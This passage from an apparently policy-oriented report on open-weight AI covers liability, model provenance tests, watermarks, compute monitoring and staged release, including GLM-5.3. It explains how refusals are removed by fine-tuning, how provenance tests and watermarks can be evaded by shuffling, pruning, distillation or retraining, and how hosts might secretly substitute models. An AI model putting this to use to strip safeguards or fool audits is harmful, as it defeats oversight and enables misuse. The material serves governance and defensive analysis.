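| Liable for all harm | $8.2 million | −$3.2 million | Don't publish |

In this example, liability for carelessness gives the best result, and full liability costs users $50 million in benefits. But if users gained only $1 million, the release would do more harm than good, and only full liability would stop it. Liability for carelessness also leaves victims with $8 million in losses, and it works only if courts can determine what reasonable care would have been. That is difficult while researchers still disagree about which safeguards survive tampering.

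Lawmakers have mostly avoided the question of who is responsible for a modified model. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, including harm from some derivatives. SB 53 instead imposed duties to publish and report. Liability rules would also have limited reach, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If American or European developers stopped releasing weights, many users would probably switch to Chinese models, whose developers would be hard to hold liable in local courts.

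The EU's ban on abusive image systems offers a possible compromise, in which the developer is responsible for what its model foreseeably does as released, and whoever significantly modifies it is responsible for the rest. This depends on what counts as significant. Removing a language model's refusals can cost a few thousand dollars, and a developer knows before release that somebody will do it. If that counts as a significant modification, the developer isn't responsible for one of the most predictable kinds of misuse, but if it doesn't, hardly any open-weight model has adequate safeguards. A court could avoid both results by asking which precautions the developer could reasonably have taken before release, and whether they would have prevented or reduced the harm.

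## Verifying which model is running and how it is used

Courts, customers and governments can enforce a rule about an AI model only if they can check the relevant facts. Open weights make it much easier for outsiders to check which model they are dealing with and whether it is the tested version, but nearly impossible to check what people are using it for or whether its owners have retired their copies.

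| What an outsider wants to verify | Open-weight model | Closed hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Which model this is | Compare the weights with known models | Trust the operator, or study the answers |
| Whether it is the tested version | Compare the files | Trust the operator, who can change the model at any time |
| What people use it for | Nobody can see private use | The operator has records and could show them to an auditor |
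| Whether copies have been retired | No one can list the copies | Customers can see that the service has ended, but not that the operator deleted the file |

### What a published file lets outsiders test

Anyone who downloads a model can test it without the developer's permission, and anyone else can repeat the test. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of openness, because outside researchers can compare a developer's claims with what the model does. Testers can also attack the model with the same tools real attackers would use.

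For example, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used the FP8 version, which is compressed to 8 bits per weight, instead of the 16-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve FP8 to its own customers. To check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had damaged the model, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmarks, one on science and one on mathematics, and got matching results. It couldn't do the same with the American models, which it could access only through hosted services.

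CAISI's results apply only to the model file and configuration it tested. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that specified the answer format, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own hosted service or any other company's, and it warned that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. Z.ai's service might have filters that block requests the bare model would answer, and another host might compress the model further. A hospital that uses GLM-5.2 through a host therefore can't assume that CAISI's findings describe the system it uses.

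### File hashes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, the most common kind, produces 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. If a tester publishes the hashes of the files it tested, a hospital can download the model, calculate the hashes and confirm within minutes that it has the same files.

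The sensitivity that makes hashes reliable also limits their use. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that a model's hash stops matching after any change to the weights, including fine-tuning and compression, or even after the model is saved in another format. A mismatch proves that the files differ, but it can't show whether the difference comes from a harmless conversion or a hidden backdoor. This matters in practice because many of the files on Hugging Face are converted copies.

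Anyone can check a compressed copy by compressing the original weights again and comparing the hashes, if the compression program is public and always gives the same output. This doesn't work for fine-tuned copies unless whoever made them publishes the data and every setting. Even then, small differences between chips can change the result.

Hugging Face also lets uploaders name the model theirs was derived from. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026), these labels are optional and there is no mechanism for verifying them. Missing or wrong labels needn't be dishonest, since an uploader may forget to fill in the field or may be passing on someone else's file.

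### Comparing weights to establish descent

Two models trained from different random starting weights end up with unrelated weights, even if their developers used the same training data. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. An investigator who has both models' weights can therefore look for shared ancestry by measuring how similar the weights are.

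*AttnDiff* (2026) gives scores on one simple measure of this kind for models derived from Meta's Llama 2 7B. A score of 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction.

| Derivative | Tokens of further training | Similarity to Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 0.998 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.997 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.939 |
| CodeLLaMA | 500 billion | 0.530 |
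| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.505 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the score, and only companies or well-funded research groups can afford enough training to change it substantially. Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it, is a cheaper way to defeat the measure. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that this kind of score shows almost no similarity between a model and its pruned version. A newer measure, based on how a model processes its input, stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model in that study.

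Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a more sensitive test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The order of the thousands of internal units in each layer of a model is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change the model's answers. If one model descends from another, unit 17 in the first usually still resembles unit 17 in the second, whereas unrelated models have no such correspondence. The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely the order of the matched units agrees. Because every order is equally likely for unrelated models, Zhu and colleagues could calculate exactly how often that much agreement would occur by chance.

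Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 design, the test identified all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma. The probabilities of a chance match were extremely small. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was derived from Llama 2 70B.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first works out which units correspond. This test doesn't give exact probabilities, but it behaved as expected on 141 unrelated pairs. It also detected every related pair they tried, even when they had retrained whole layers from scratch, and it works on models of different designs. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B were used in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

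Thakur and Khoury's own method also still works after shuffling. It perfectly separated related from unrelated models in their main benchmark, but that benchmark had only 45 pairs, and its language models had only about 30 million parameters. In a test on public models, it correctly classified three descendants of Llama 2 and seven unrelated models with a similar design. The method requires both models to have the same number and width of layers. It can show that two models share an ancestor, but not which came first.

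The direction matters because a parent's flaws and licence conditions pass to its descendants and not the other way round. Ogawa and colleagues infer it from the probabilities that models give to known texts. Fine-tuning on a task makes the examples from that task more probable, and later descendants mostly keep this change:

change in fit = average log-probability under model B − average log-probability under model A

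The fit should improve clearly on one task, the one used to make B, if B is a direct child of A, and on two tasks if B is a grandchild. By checking every pair this way, Ogawa and colleagues identified the correct parent 74% of the time in small family trees, where guessing would succeed about 17% of the time or less. They knew the original model, had every member of the family, and had examples of the actual training data. An investigator with an anonymous upload would rarely have all that. The method also leaves out merged models, which have more than one parent.

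Weight comparison can't detect distillation if the student model started from fresh weights, however closely it imitates the teacher. A company that wants to hide that its model derives from a rival's can therefore distill the rival's model instead of fine-tuning it, although distillation costs more.

### Recognising a model by its answers

An outsider can often only send requests to a model and read the replies. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) showed that this can be enough to tell whether one model was derived from another. They gave two models the same random prompts and counted how often both produced the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, they compared this count with how often the suspected descendant agreed with several unrelated models. On more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the true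 parent–child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it identified were correct. However, they assumed that nobody was deliberately disguising a model's origin.

A developer can also plant a behavioural fingerprint by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives that answer, it probably came from the developer's weights. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that light fine-tuning completely erased an older fingerprint, while its own stayed close to 100% detectable after the model was merged with a mathematics model. In tests reported in *FPEdit* (2025), another fingerprint survived compression almost perfectly and never appeared in response to ordinary prompts. Both results come from the fingerprints' designers, and an attacker can try changes they didn't, as with tamper-resistant training. Planted fingerprints also can't identify models already released without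 them.

Customers of hosting companies have a related problem, which *Ventor-QTest* (2026) calls a "verification gap". A customer who pays for a particular open-weight model sees only the text the host returns and any information the host chooses to add, so a dishonest host could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Published weights make this easier to detect, because an auditor can run the genuine model and compare its outputs with the host's.

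*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that works in four steps:

1. The auditor sends the host 200 prompts and collects the answers.
2. The auditor runs the genuine model and calculates how improbable each answer is, relative to that model's typical answers.
3. The auditor adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, since honest hosts use different settings for how random the answers should be.
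4. The auditor counts the answers that are still very improbable. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip. Across 26 apparently honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the audit detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated combinations of model and settings. But when an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform replaced the newer one under ordinary user settings, the audit never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

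Compression is harder to detect than substitution because the underlying model is the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that whether an auditor can spot a 4-bit copy sold as a 16-bit one depends on the model and the test questions. *DiFR* (2025) recommends asking the host to turn off randomness and checking the answers token by token against the real weights. This works well for honest mistakes, such as a host formatting its input wrongly, but a dishonest host might recognise the unusual requests and answer them with the right model.

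Cryptography could eventually give a stronger guarantee. *Sable* (2026) describes a system in which the host supplies a mathematical proof that a particular answer came from particular weights. A public registry would store a short code for the weights, and anyone with the open-weight model could recalculate the code instead of trusting the registry. Checking the proofs takes enough resources that the system suits auditors better than ordinary customers. It also currently works only for open-weight models, because each proof reveals some of the weights, and a company using it for a closed model would end up publishing the model.

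### Small error rates and two million models

A test that works well on one suspect model can be nearly useless for searching a whole platform. Suppose a platform has two million public models, and an investigator wants to find the descendants of one model that turned out to have a dangerous flaw. The test finds 90% of true descendants but wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. If hardly any of the models are descendants, there will be about:

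2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 false matches

How much this matters depends on how many true descendants there are.

| True descendants on the platform | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 | 20,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 19,980 | 8% |
| 170,000 | 153,000 | 18,300 | 89% |

The last row is about the size of the Qwen family. Someone could reasonably use this test to estimate how widely people have adapted Qwen, but not to find a single stolen model or to accuse the uploader of a rare one. For the same reason, the 90–95% accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured wouldn't hold in a search where true descendants were much rarer than in their benchmarks.

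One remedy is to run a second test on the matches. If it also has a 1% false-match rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, only about 200 of the 20,000 false matches will remain. But the errors may not be independent. Two behavioural tests could both falsely match unrelated models trained on very similar data, so it would be better to follow a behavioural test with a comparison of weights.

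Zhu and colleagues' exact probabilities solve this better where they apply. An investigator could accept only matches that would happen by chance once in a billion comparisons, and expect about 0.002 false matches across the platform. Thakur and Khoury's method can't support such a strict threshold, because it judges a match by comparing it with known unrelated models. With seven of them, it can show at best that a match this good would happen by chance at most one time in eight. Adding more fine-tuned versions of the same seven wouldn't help much, since only independently trained models count, and there are far fewer than a billion of those.

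Mapping every relationship on the platform would be a much larger job because its two million models form about two trillion pairs. Casper and colleagues consider this impractical with current methods. They also found no mention of provenance tools in the technical reports for 16 widely used or frequently misused families of open models. Some developers may use such tools without saying so, but outsiders can't check for a fingerprint they don't know about.

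### Watermarks and content labels

Nobody outside can observe a model on a private machine, so any attempt to trace its use has to start from what it produces. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that a detector can recognise. In a common scheme for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into a "green" group and the rest, with a new division at each step. The model slightly favours green tokens, which readers don't notice. The detector uses the key to count them:

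z = (green tokens − γ × all tokens) ÷ √(all tokens × γ × (1 − γ))

Here γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is 0.25, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 has a z of about 4.9, which would almost never happen by chance. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag any text with 65 or more green tokens.

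The operator of a hosted model can add this pattern while the software chooses tokens. Someone with the weights can skip that step, so the developer of an open-weight model has to train the pattern into the weights instead. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 2 7B and then modified the model in ways users commonly do. The table gives their results for one leading method, with the detector set to flag 5% of ordinary texts by mistake.

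| Modification | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98–99% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 52% |
| Equal merge with the original, unmarked model | 50% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% |

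Compression does little harm because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on general text does the most damage, since the new examples come from people or models that don't use the pattern. The 99% for mathematics applies only to news-style text, which Gloaguen and colleagues used for the test. Detection fell considerably on mathematical text, the subject of the fine-tuning.

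Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found the same weakness in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. With a stricter limit of 1% false positives, fine-tuning reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. They then trained a watermark to survive merging by simulating a merge at every training step. With one popular merging method, this improved detection by 25 percentage points on average. This is useful because Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models, but fine-tuning still weakens the watermark.

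None of these modifications was meant to remove the watermark. Someone trying to remove it could fine-tune the model for longer or have an unwatermarked model rewrite the text.

Content labels are even easier to avoid. A label is a record attached to a file, often digitally signed, identifying the tool that made the file. A hosted image generator can attach one to every picture, but someone running an open model can leave out the labelling software. Tse and colleagues accept that open release makes it impossible to ensure that AI-generated content is reliably labelled. Labels can still identify AI-generated pictures from the many people who use an honest host and have no reason to remove them, but a missing label is not evidence that a person made the picture.

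Even a perfect watermark would reveal little about how people use a model. It could link a scam email to a family of models, but thousands of people might be running those models. Someone who reads a model's instructions for making a weapon doesn't publish any text for a detector to examine. Watermarks are most useful for estimating how much of the public internet came from a particular model, and they are less useful for finding the person responsible for a particular harm.

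### Agreements between states

Governments that worry about open-weight models might agree to limit what their developers train or release, and each would want to check that the others were complying. Arms control offers a precedent, but its inspectors count objects that are hard to make and can't be copied. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each side checked the other's work. Replacing a destroyed missile would have required a factory, which inspectors could also watch.

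Even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on a portable disk, and every copy works as well as the original. If two governments agreed to destroy a closed model, an inspector could check the file's hash and watch a technician erase it, but another copy might be stored elsewhere. If thousands of people had already downloaded the model, the governments couldn't identify everyone they needed to inspect.

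A promise not to release a model is much easier to verify, at least if the release is public. Anyone can download the file, and a comparison of weights could show that it came from a particular developer even if somebody had altered it. Inspectors would need a copy of the developer's original weights, which a company might be reluctant to provide. They also couldn't tell from the file whether the government had allowed the release or a thief was responsible. The weights of Miqu-70B showed that it was derived from Llama 2, but not who leaked it. Inspectors might never discover a secret transfer to an ally or a criminal group.

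### What monitoring of large computing sites could verify

Governments could instead monitor the chips. A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, takes about seven million hours on one H100 chip, or a month on 10,000 of them. A site of that size uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to verify rules about such runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector could check later. The developer would record the training run, including its data and code. The inspector could repeat short parts of the training to confirm that the recorded run produced the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

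Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If they choose chips at random, the chance of finding at least one that took part in a secret run is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips in the secret run)^(number of chips inspected)

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them to train a forbidden model. Inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. But if someone runs Kimi K3 on a single server with eight chips, inspecting 300 gives about a 0.2% chance. Inspectors would have to examine more than 300,000 chips to reach 95%. These figures assume that every chip is on the register and that nobody has tampered with the snapshots.

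Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extended this approach from training to large-scale use. They described six largely independent ways for states to check compliance, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes to protect whistleblowers. Using several at once is important because a government might secretly defeat any one of them. The researchers thought states could eventually verify rules on work involving thousands of advanced chips, but that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or properly tested.

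Proofs like *Sable*'s could help by showing that a large host really runs an approved model. Similar proofs for training are further off. Casper and colleagues say that proving a whole training run for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computing power. Such proofs also work better for simple facts, such as whether a developer excluded certain data, than for questions of judgement, such as whether the safety training was good.

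These measures would miss small private use. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 1/3,000 of the chip time of a training run at the EU threshold, and running a finished model can take even less. Shavit deliberately excluded consumer devices from the proposal, and Baker and colleagues considered only large-scale work. Monitoring home computers and small company servers would seriously intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, and it would still not cover machines never connected to the internet.

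Better training methods could also weaken the monitoring of large sites. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, a fixed threshold will no longer cover it. Lowering the threshold would bring in more universities and ordinary businesses, making inspections more expensive and prompting more objections. Inspectors would have their best chance to check an open-weight model before release, while its weights are still at a few large sites and the developer can show them how it trained the model.

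## Worst-case testing and staged release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still limit who gets them or keep them private. Some developers therefore try to find out before release what an attacker could modify the model to do, and some widen access in stages, publishing the weights last. Both practices help, but testers can only try the attacks they think of, and a delay is useful only if someone uses it to study or reduce the risks.

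### Judging a model by what others could make of it

The operator of a hosted model can reasonably test it with refusals and filters switched on, because customers will use that version. For an open-weight model, the same test covers only people who do not modify the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI criticize earlier open-model reports on these grounds in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the study that accompanied gpt-oss in August 2025. Those reports, including the ones for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

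Testing a model only as released can be misleading. On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts, about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the model's gains in biology partly to the missing refusals and partly to greater ability.

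Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more when the model is larger. If so, refusal tests are least informative for the largest models.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues examined how gpt-oss compared with models people could already use, and how much capability a determined attacker could add to it. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They tested biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, the third severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level there.

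OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. It then trained the model to solve biology problems using a web browser and, separately, hacking puzzles using a computer terminal. It used the same training software for this as for its own reasoning models.

The comparison included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the ordinary version. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

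| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | Worse | About level with all three |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
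| Four outside biology tests (average) | About level | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, which is closer to laboratory work than answering written questions.

The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking performance. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private,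 but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and, according to OpenAI's model card, agreed that even the fine-tuned model was below High in both areas. OpenAI then published the weights.

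### What the test could have missed

An attacker might find a better method than the testers did. Wallace and colleagues argue that they used OpenAI's most effective training methods on a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, so they didn't expect dramatic gains. They also tried several other ways to improve its hacking, none of which added more than four percentage points. But they acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and included no real-world flaws still unknown to the software's makers.

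Z.ai's later experience suggests that more and better training can matter a great deal. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and all the improvement came from later training, according to its documentation page, *GLM-5.3*. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real software flaws, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. If Z.ai had decided in June not to publish any model that others could train to reach 50%, GLM-5.2 would have seemed well under that limit, yet about two months later a further-trained version of the same base model exceeded it.

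Z.ai is a model developer with its own data and a large supply of chips, so few attackers could have done the same with GLM-5.2. The budget OpenAI assumed, a few million dollars, might not be enough. But a well-funded state could probably do it, and a company might do it for ordinary commercial reasons and then publish the result.

Tools also improve after release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools, and that software which divides a task among several agents might have raised the scores. They argue that the comparison still probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, because they gave the rival open models neither the extra training nor the same tools. That is a reasonable argument about the risk this release added, but it doesn't address the total risk if better tools make every open model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against considering only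 the added risk.

The hardest objection to answer is that OpenAI set its own threshold. It defined High, ran most of the tests, and compared gpt-oss with a product it had itself rated below High. The nonprofit SecureBio worked with Wallace and colleagues on the outside biology tests, and METR and others gave feedback. Wallace and colleagues also published enough about the method for other developers to copy the general approach. Outside testers can check a score, but OpenAI still decided what score was too high. That choice mattered because OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology when it released gpt-oss.

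More testing may not remove the uncertainty. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

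Zhang argues that developers should at least describe the assumed attacker before they start testing, just as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan in advance. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money and time. For an open-weight model, it should probably cover both the skilled team that modifies the model and the novice who downloads the result. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns help to novices, but no novice could have done the fine-tuning in its study.

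### Lower thresholds for open weights

Many large developers have written policies that link test results to safeguards. These policies became common after an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Zhang describes them as sets of if-then commitments. A company might restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and might not release it publicly at all if it crosses a higher one, as Anthropic decided with its Mythos model. Nearly all the published policies have thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for hacking. Zhang adds that the policies' effectiveness is largely untested, and that it is unclear whether companies would follow them under pressure.

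Many of these safeguards depend on hosting the model. The framework that Tse and colleagues published in 2026 adapts the approach to open weights. It uses four dimensions to judge whether a release is acceptable:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people will run the model, and what oversight they will have.
- **Threat source** is who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, mistakes and unexpected behaviour in modified versions.
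- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without safeguards, especially at steps where an attacker would otherwise get stuck.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, for example through good cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge all four together instead of setting a separate test for each.

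They give three reasons for a lower capability threshold for open weights. Publishing the weights makes them available to every kind of attacker at once. The model will run in places with no filters or monitoring. Developers also have to consider what a well-resourced group could make the model do by fine-tuning it, whereas the operator of a hosted model can assess the system it intends to run. A capability that is acceptable behind working safeguards may therefore be too dangerous to publish.

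Tse and colleagues don't give a figure for how much lower the threshold should be. They also think it could rise over time if the open-source community proves good at finding and fixing threats. The developer then assigns the model to one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions modified for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems through whatever feedback is available |
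| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

The green zone sets a demanding standard because it covers uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as the model the developer publishes. The yellow zone is harder to apply. A developer can restrict a model while it keeps the weights private, but most of those restrictions disappear once it publishes the weights. Because staging alone merely postpones the risk, the last stage is justified only if the risk has since fallen or turned out to be smaller than the developer feared.

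The framework also doesn't resolve which society's resilience a developer should judge by. Tse and colleagues note that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But people can download a public file almost anywhere, so a developer that judges by conditions in a well-prepared country may expose a less prepared one. The cautious choice would be to judge by the least prepared country, though a few badly defended networks could then determine what everyone else may have.

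The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai, which helped write it, has an interest in being able to publish. Still, it sets a higher standard than some past releases met. It treats testing deliberately modified models as a necessary step before publication and lists peer review as good practice. DeepSeek's R1 paper was peer reviewed at *Nature*, but appeared there in September 2025, almost eight months after the weights were released.

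### Opening access in steps

A full staged release starts with vetted testers, moves to hosted access and then to downloads for approved users, and ends with public weights. Developers can skip a stage or stop before the end.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | What experts can make the model do, and what flaws it finds in real software | There may be too few testers or too little time |
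| Hosted access | How large numbers of people use and misuse the model | Serious attackers can wait for the weights |
| Gated download | What approved researchers find when they examine and modify the weights | One person can leak a copy |
| Public weights | What everyone else does with the model, if they publish it | The developer can't reverse the decision |

Hosted access can give a false sense of security, because if customers rarely get past the filters, that is good evidence that the filters work but not that the model is safe without them. Records of abuse are still useful for learning what people want to do. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models as an indirect sign of what people may be doing with downloaded ones.

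Gated download requires users to apply for access. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page on Hugging Face, uses a reproduction of Z.ai's application form for security partners as its gate. An organisation logs in and applies, and someone reviews the request by hand before granting access.

Once approved, however, each recipient has a complete copy. If recipients act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

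chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − chance per recipient)^(number of recipients)

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 18% with 20 recipients, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. Widening access therefore helps more researchers but makes a leak more likely. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. An employee of a customer with early access leaked Mistral's Miqu-70B. Developers can reduce this risk by having testers work on the developers' machines, but this limits how freely testers can modify the model.

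A rival can also make the remaining stages much less useful by releasing a similar model first. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, from the smallest version in February to the full model in November. In August, two graduate students published their own full-size version. A developer that keeps waiting after a rival publishes can still learn more about its own model, but the delay does very little to protect the public. The developer may also lose customers while it waits, which gives companies a reason to shorten each stage.

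### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners used the model first, in controlled environments. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai then opened broader access, including through its API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the weights were published on the evening of 28 August.

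According to its documentation, Z.ai added training on finding vulnerabilities and expected the model to get better at that. The company was surprised when, as training continued, the model also began to plan complete attacks, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. The scores below are Z.ai's, from that documentation and the *GLM-5.3* model card on Hugging Face.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
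|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and triggering flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed in six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 was only slightly better at finding flaws than Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. It was much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting flaws, but well behind Mythos 5. The release therefore added most to exploitation, the stage that matters most to attackers. Defenders often only need to find flaws, which they can then fix.

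Work with partners did produce useful results. Since GLM-5.2, Z.ai and several Chinese security teams have used its models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Of these vulnerabilities, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some had gone unnoticed for decades. Z.ai lists the flaws publicly as it discloses them. But much of this work must have come before the two-week delay, and flaws still have to be fixed after they are found.

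Two weeks is enough time to run many tests but too little for most organisations to prepare. Anthropic gave its partners much longer with Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to them since the spring. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and that it took about five months for similar abilities to become public in GLM-5.3. Anthropic is defending its own policy here, but a head start of months is more useful than two weeks to someone who has to patch thousands of machines.

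Z.ai also chose the length of the delay in advance and published on schedule. The tests could have changed the outcome only if the company was willing to miss its date. The model card gives detailed hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so readers can't tell what the evaluators found or what would have stopped the release. The model's refusals did not last, because other people put modified versions online within days. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would probably have predicted this, and Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people changed the model.

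An outside assessment by the US government's CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but it came out on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights were released. Defenders could still use the findings, but it was too late for them to inform the decision to publish the weights.

The licence for GLM-5.3 keeps one limited control on use. IT之家 reports that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. This covers a few very large cloud companies, which already have security teams, but not smaller hosts or anyone who runs the model privately. The model card has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones.

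Even so, the staged release was more careful than publishing everything on the first day. The delay was a minor inconvenience for users, and it gave Z.ai a chance to find a serious problem while it could still act. The process would have been more convincing if Z.ai had announced beforehand which results would lead it to keep the weights private.

### Researchers outside the gate

Vetting also keeps out people who would have used the model well. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting flaws. A student, a freelance security researcher or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no organisation to register. Z.ai's restrictions kept such people out for two weeks, but permanent restrictions could exclude them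 for as long as the model is useful.

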